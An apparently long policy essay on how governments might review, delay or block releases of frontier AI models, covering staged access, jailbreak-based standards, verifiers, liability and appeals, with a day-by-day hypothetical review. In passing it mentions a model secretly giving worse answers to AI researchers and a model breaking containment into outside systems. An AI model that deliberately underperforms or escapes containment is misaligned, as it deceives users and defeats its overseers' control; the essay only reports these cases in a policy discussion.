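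No public evidence shows that officials held back a model in 2026 to keep a flaw unpatched, although such a decision would probably be secret. The National Security Agency did issue an alert about PHP on the day of the fix. Congress could reduce the temptation to do so by requiring officials to report any flaw they find while reviewing a model, unless someone outside the agency approves an exception.

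### Who gets left out

Early access is commercially valuable. The first Glasswing partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and a smaller competitor without access could not offer its customers the same searches. Developers could limit this advantage by letting early partners use the model only on their own code. But that would also stop security firms from using it to help clients who lack access.

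Small defenders often maintain important software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warned that open-source developers and makers of industrial control software may lack access or the staff to use it. Anthropic's own scans partly address the lack of access. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the company also merged Glasswing in October into a programme with three levels of access, and smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers can apply.

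Those access levels let a developer give users different permissions, so the public doesn't have to wait for the model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attempts at simulated attacks. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. The model completed four with the lowest level of special access and 34 with the middle level, which is meant for teams that test defences by attacking them. If the safeguards hold, this approach achieves much of what a delay would, with fewer drawbacks. But if someone finds a serious jailbreak, attackers get the stronger model immediately.

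Foreign allies fared worst. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. Ten days later the export controls cut off everyone's access, and the American organisations got theirs back first. People abroad still benefit when Microsoft repairs Windows, but nobody with Mythos checks the software that a foreign bank or power company writes for itself. Critics quoted in American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* had already complained that limiting access to a few American companies left other systems exposed.

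Another objection is that rivals will soon have similar models anyway. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have them within 6 to 12 months. That same month, officials were worried enough about GPT-5.6 to limit its release. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security company Aisle had by April reproduced many of Anthropic's published findings with smaller public models, although a flaw is easier to find once someone has described it. Rival models shorten the defenders' head start, and an open-weight model that caught up would end it. But defenders who expect a rival model in three months have good reason to use those months, as Microsoft's engineers tried to do.

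### When officials control the list

A developer can stage a release voluntarily. When Anthropic picked its first partners in April, it decided for itself who could have Mythos and when to add others. It lost that freedom later that month, when the White House objected to its expansion plan. By the end of June, the Commerce Department was approving the users of Mythos 5, so staged release had come to require government permission.

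The October programme is harder to classify. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for its highest level, which is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. If officials only supply information about applicants, Anthropic still decides whom to admit. If Anthropic cannot admit an applicant officials oppose, the government has a veto over access at that level, though not over the model's general release.

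The June order has the developer and the government choose trusted partners together, which leaves the same point open. The testing is voluntary if the developer can add a partner over the government's objection and release the model publicly on a date it sets. If it can do neither, it needs the government's permission, even if every partner is a sensible choice.

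## Who tests, who decides and how a refusal can be challenged

The harm a permission requirement does to a developer depends largely on who tests the model, what finding justifies a refusal, how long the process may take, what happens if officials miss the deadline, and who hears an appeal. Executive Order 14409 specifies only who decides which models are covered and how long the government's own early access may last. It has no rules for refusals or appeals because participation is officially voluntary.

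Since May, people on all sides have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Even some firm opponents of licensing would prefer a written process to the present one. Londoño called FDA-style approval deeply flawed and undesirable for AI, but pointed out that a system Congress set up would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

### Who tests the model

Mowshowitz wanted CAISI to do the testing, under formal procedures that covered only the biggest models of the leading developers. He wanted it to test every important model even if officials had no power to refuse a release, so that they would have information to act on if a truly alarming model appeared. He did not specify a standard, a deadline or an appeal process.

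Ball and Frazier also wanted CAISI to do the testing, over two or three weeks before a model's general release, with no power to block it. CAISI would use objective, publicly disclosed tests tied to a clear account of how an attacker might use the model. In their example, a developer releases a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections. Politicians could then blame the model for a disputed count, but a completed government test would make that charge much harder to believe. The James Madison Institute endorsed this plan as an alternative to licensing because it needs no new law. By contrast, a Just Security article described the June order, which uses a similar window, as a sturdy foundation for review that the administration had undermined by not making it binding.

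CAISI's weakness is that it belongs to the Commerce Department. The White House's interventions in April and June showed that its staff may know how to judge a model and still have little say. Londoño predicted that any agency with the power to approve models would become politicised and succumb to regulatory capture, in which the companies it oversees steer it.

Ball would move the technical judgements out of government. He drew on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets", in which elected officials decide how much risk the public should accept and competing private bodies, under public oversight, work out how to measure and limit it. In Hyperdimensional, Ball illustrated this division with two disputes over Fable 5. Anthropic had at first made the model secretly give worse answers to people doing advanced AI research, and Ball thought politicians could judge whether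 that was fair without any technical evaluation. But the severity of a jailbreak is a technical question, and he thought the White House was badly placed to answer it.

Private verification soon reached Congress. In June, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* included independent verification organisations. The most detailed version is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill from Trahan and Obernolte. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report on the developer's safety measures at least every six months. The bill requires licences for verifiers but not for models, so no release has to wait for a report.

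One objection is that the developer picks and pays its own verifier. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that without government licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Frontier Act partly addresses this. A verifier must show that it is independent of the industry, and it can lose its licence if models it verified are found to lack adequate safeguards. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which gives them less reason to be careful.

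Anthropic (2026) suggested a better remedy in its June Advanced AI Framework. The government would rate evaluators, and could assign the best of them to developers at random in high-stakes cases. An evaluator can't win business by being lenient if the developer doesn't choose it. Random assignment needs several competent evaluators, though, and Anthropic conceded that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar problem with OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which includes audits and risk evaluations that rely on methods nobody has developed yet. One reader of Ball's May essay compared private verification to accounting, where private firms audit companies against common standards under public oversight, but AI auditors have no equivalent standards.

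The White House has gone ahead with auditors anyway. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

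The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor may start work before knowing what to check. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* noted that the document has no penalties, supervising agency or technical standards for auditors. An auditor who finds a problem reports it to the board committee, and the company still decides whether to release the model. Since no official can refuse a release under the accord, developers do not need permission under it. The accord also does not protect a developer if officials block a release by other means.

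### Why "no jailbreaks" fails as a standard

No developer could satisfy the rule that Anthropic inferred from the Fable 5 directive, under which a single narrow jailbreak justifies a recall. Testers cannot prove that a model has no jailbreaks, because people can phrase a request in endless ways.

The public also tries far more phrasings than any test team. Suppose one attempt in a million succeeds. A team that makes 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding a jailbreak, while users who make 100 million attempts will succeed about 100 times. Most models would pass the review and then fail soon after release. The rule would also treat a jailbreak of a weak model as seriously as a jailbreak of Mythos. And it would push developers to make their models refuse anything related to security, including requests from defenders.

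A comparative standard is based on how much more an attacker can do with the jailbroken model than with tools already available. Skilled testers could measure this by attempting complete attacks on simulated networks, with the same amount of time and computing for each tool. The model's uplift is the share of attacks they finish with the jailbroken model minus the share they finish with the best tool anyone can already get. Officials would refuse a release only if the uplift exceeded a published limit. If Anthropic's tests are right, the uplift from Amazon's jailbreak was about zero on the tasks Amazon tried.

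This standard can allow a large increase in small steps. With a limit of 20 percentage points, ten successive models that each add four points would all pass, but together they would add 40. Officials would therefore also need to compare each model with the tools available on a fixed date.

The Frontier Act allows a narrower comparison. In deciding whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, officials must ignore information that people can already find in similar form in a textbook or any other source that isn't a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic therefore could not have invoked this exclusion by arguing that GPT-5.5 found the same flaws as Fable 5. It might have had a stronger argument under another clause, which counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available".

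### How high the bar should be

In June Amodei's company asked the government to take on a power to "block or deter dangerous deployments", in the words of Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Quartz (2026), the power would cover four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. An agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

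- The developer had not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. That would have stopped an official from recalling Fable 5 out of alarm or dislike, but it would also leave the agency unable to act if government testers found a danger that the developer's evaluator had missed.

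A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, set a higher bar for blocking a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* also reported.

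In a post quoted by Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bar "absurdly high". By his reading, officials would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would not have to defer to their view, and would have to weigh the harm to the developer but would not be required to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. In partial defence, Bullock argued that someone who takes the risks seriously might still limit emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse those powers. Use of that kind of power had deprived Anthropic of its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

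Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, and that the bar for using the power could not be so high that officials never used it. Mowshowitz was not satisfied. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick challenge in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.

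The two sides are partly worried about different mistakes, and a simple calculation shows how they trade off. Let *C* be the cost of holding back a safe model, *H* the cost of releasing a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. Holding it back is the better choice if *pH* is greater than *(1 - p)C*, which means

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a wrongful hold costs $2 billion. If the danger is $1 billion in damage, the level at which the bills start to apply, officials should be at least 67% sure before they act. If the danger is $100 billion, 2% is enough. If an appeal could end a wrongful hold sooner and cut its cost to $0.5 billion, that 2% would drop to 0.5%.

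A brief hold therefore needs much weaker evidence than a long one, and a fast appeal helps to justify a lower standard of evidence for the first order. This favours Mowshowitz's approach for the first few weeks and something closer to Anthropic's after that. But an official who wants to punish a company can always claim a 1% chance of an enormous disaster, which is hard to refute, so a low standard is only safe if officials have to base the estimate on a published test.

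The Frontier Act has two such steps. The commerce secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, but needs a full written finding to issue a final one. Both orders require an "imminent catastrophic risk", with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The term is less strict than it sounds because the bill defines it as a "present or impending" risk, and a model available today can pose a present risk even if nobody knows of a planned attack.

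### Deadlines and what happens when they pass

De Mooy accepted pre-release security review as reasonable, but wanted it to have a maximum length and to end in release by default. The GPT-5.6 case had left it unclear when the government's review period began, what justified extending it and what happened when it expired. She would require every review to end in one of five ways, with written reasons: release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power.

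The default outcome matters more than the length of the review window. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for approval, or pay $1 million for each day they deployed one without complying, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Ball described their bill as a federally mandated "veto point". Where a release needs approval, officials can block it by doing nothing, without giving a reason or making a decision the developer could appeal. If the default is release, officials have to decide to block a model and defend that decision.

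If a model can be released by default once the review deadline passes, an understaffed agency may run out of time and let a dangerous model through. It may also issue a poorly supported refusal on the last day to protect itself. A provisional order blocking release, with its own short deadline, is a reasonable way to address the first problem, provided officials cannot keep renewing it.

Under the Frontier Act, a provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and the secretary cannot issue another unless the facts are materially different. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, so a restriction could last for years, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

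### Who hears an appeal

Ball's comparison with drug regulation was mainly about procedure. When the FDA turns down a drug, it must rely on reasons listed in its statute and explain the problems in detail in writing. The company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Ball said he was not proposing an FDA for AI and did not think the FDA was perfect. But in June the government, which said it was not licensing anything, gave Anthropic none of these protections.

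De Mooy asked for similar protections, including a clear path out of any restriction and an appeal to a different government authority. The Frontier Act grants most of them. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The department must hand over all the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington.

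These protections have gaps. The hearing officer may be someone the secretary picked, and courts can review only constitutional claims until the order becomes final. A developer could therefore wait up to 45 days before a judge looks at the facts. Anthropic's draft makes the government go to court first, which is closer to Freedman's safeguards. The secretary must consult the department's AI security official but can ignore the advice. The secretary has to apply a technical test before making a finding only if the secretary has published one, which gives the secretary a reason not to publish one.

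The bill's most useful protection for developers may be that no official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A developer could sue over any attempt to bypass it. This rule would have made the June directive much harder to defend. An official could still try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as the danger of foreign military use that Lutnick cited. Anthropic's draft reportedly has a similar rule, but Cimino said that it "doesn't replace" export controls. If he is right, the government could lose in court under the new law and then send another export letter.

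| Design | Who tests | Ground for refusal | Time limit | If the limit passes | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, May | CAISI | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Ball and Frazier, May | CAISI | None | Two or three weeks | The developer can release | Not needed |
| Ball, June | Competing private bodies under public oversight | Grounds set by Congress | Left open | Left open | Within the agency, then the courts |
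| Anthropic's framework, June | An independent evaluator | One of four violations | No wait before release | A provisional restriction ends unless a court upholds it | Fast court review |
| Frontier Act, July | Licensed verifiers | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 at a time | The order lapses | The department, then a federal court |
| De Mooy, August | Government | Published standards | A fixed maximum | The developer can release | Another government authority |
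| White House accord, September | An outside auditor | None | None | Nothing | None; the company decides |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Registered evaluators | Imminent catastrophic risk | No wait before release | No restriction without a court order | A judge decides from the start |

### Doing without permission

Opponents of any permission requirement think better procedures would not resolve their objection. The James Madison Institute's warning that a choke point will become a political tool applies even to a well-designed one, because a future administration can appoint different people to run it. These opponents think the law should let developers release what they like and hold them responsible for the results.

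Liability is the main alternative to vetting models before release. If a company has to pay for the harm its model causes, it has a reason to test the model carefully, and it knows far more about the model than any official does. Liability puts the cost on careless developers without delaying everyone else's releases. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft law along these lines. It combines transparency about frontier systems with the common law, the rules on negligence and similar wrongs that judges develop case by case. It also includes a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules.

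Incident reporting and transparency would give courts and the public the information they need. An Illinois bill that Anthropic supported would make developers publish safety plans and report catastrophic risks, according to Fortune (2026). The Frontier Act would require a report within 72 hours of a serious incident, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger. Using a model to break into computers is already a crime.

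This approach has a good record with ordinary products and would have avoided most of the past year's problems. No official would have had to guess how dangerous Fable 5 was, and no company would have negotiated in private for its return. The case for this approach is very strong for the great majority of AI models, which could not cause a catastrophe.

The usual reply is that liability, reporting and prosecution come into play only after someone has been hurt. That is not quite right. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful beforehand, and a report of a near miss can prevent the next accident. Courts can also order a company to stop. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to bar further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, according to Mowshowitz. (Calvin objected that Anthropic's draft would take away some of the states' power to do this.)

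Liability fails for the largest disasters because a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion, so it will spend far too little on prevention. Insurance could help, but an insurer's funds would run out too.

Victims would also find it hard to prove their case. A hacker makes the final decision to attack, may live abroad, and may have used several models. Under the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a plaintiff would have to show that the developer's lack of reasonable care was a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a sufficiently direct cause. Prosecutors have a similar problem when they cannot arrest the attacker.

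Not everyone who opposes requiring permission to release a model supports liability. Reason criticised the AI LEAD Act alongside the approval bill, arguing that both would make companies spend time "bubble-wrapping their tools". OpenAI backed a rival Illinois bill that a lobbyist for Anthropic described as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". A developer that rejects both advance review and liability afterwards would leave the public with little protection beyond its own judgement.

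Reporting rules can also miss important cases. Mowshowitz pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the usual thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. Cimino answered that Anthropic's draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. That rule would be useful even if Congress never gave anyone the power to block a release.

### One model, day by day

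Suppose Congress required a 30-day CAISI test for the few most capable models, with release allowed by default on day 31. Suppose also that officials have published rules under which uplift above 20 percentage points counts as evidence of catastrophic risk and testers must give every model the same amount of time. Refusals follow the Frontier Act's timetable. A developer submits a model, and the review goes badly.

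| Day | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer hands over the model with its safeguards | |
| 12 | Testers find a jailbreak. They complete 31 of 50 simulated attacks with it, against 9 of 50 with the best public model, an uplift of 44 points | |
| 14 | CAISI sends the developer the jailbreak and its results in writing, and invites a fix | |
| 22 | The developer returns the model with a new classifier | |
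| 27 | The first jailbreak no longer works, but a variant completes 20 of 50 attacks, an uplift of 22 points | |
| 29 | The commerce secretary issues a provisional order. Approved defenders may use the model, but the public may not | Day 30, when the test window ends |
| 32 | The developer asks for a hearing | Day 39 |
| 45 | At the hearing, the developer shows from CAISI's records that testers spent four hours on each attack with the new model and only one with the old. With equal time, the old model completes 15 of 50, which cuts the uplift to 10 points | |
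| 52 | The secretary upholds the order anyway | Day 62 |
| 57 | The secretary issues a final order for 90 days, with full written reasons | Day 59, when the provisional order lapses |
| 58 | The developer sues in Washington | |
| 66 | The judge sets a schedule | Day 68 |
| 80 | The judge sets the order aside because the department ignored its own published method. The developer releases the model | None |

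The first refusal notice works as it should. A 44-point uplift is dangerous, and the developer repairs most of it within eight days because CAISI told it exactly what was wrong. The later dispute is over a much smaller difference. With only 50 attacks per model, the margin of error on a 22-point uplift is about 17 points either way, so chance alone could put a model on the wrong side of the limit. A good rule would require more attacks when a result is that close to the limit.

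The developer wins, but 49 days late. On the figures from the earlier example of a model whose rivals do not wait, the delay costs it about 46% of the model's margin, less whatever it earns from the approved defenders. The developer has to wait almost a month after the provisional order before it can ask a judge to look at the evidence. The bill directs the court to act quickly but sets no deadline for a ruling, so a slower judge could easily add another month. Congress could fix both problems by letting the developer challenge a provisional order in court and giving the judge, say, 14 days to rule.

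If the secretary had never ruled on the hearing, the provisional order would have lapsed on day 74, and the department could not have issued another on the same facts. If the 44-point jailbreak had been impossible to fix, the final order would probably have survived in court, and the public would have waited until day 147 or later.

Other designs would have treated the same model differently. Under Ball and Frazier's proposal, CAISI would have warned the agency that helps defend American networks, and the developer could then have released the model on schedule. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and a simulated attack with no known attacker might not have been enough, even at 44 points. Under the accord, an auditor might have raised the problem with the board. Under the process officials used in June 2026,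 the developer would have had no published method to hold them to and no right to the records that revealed the testers' mistake.
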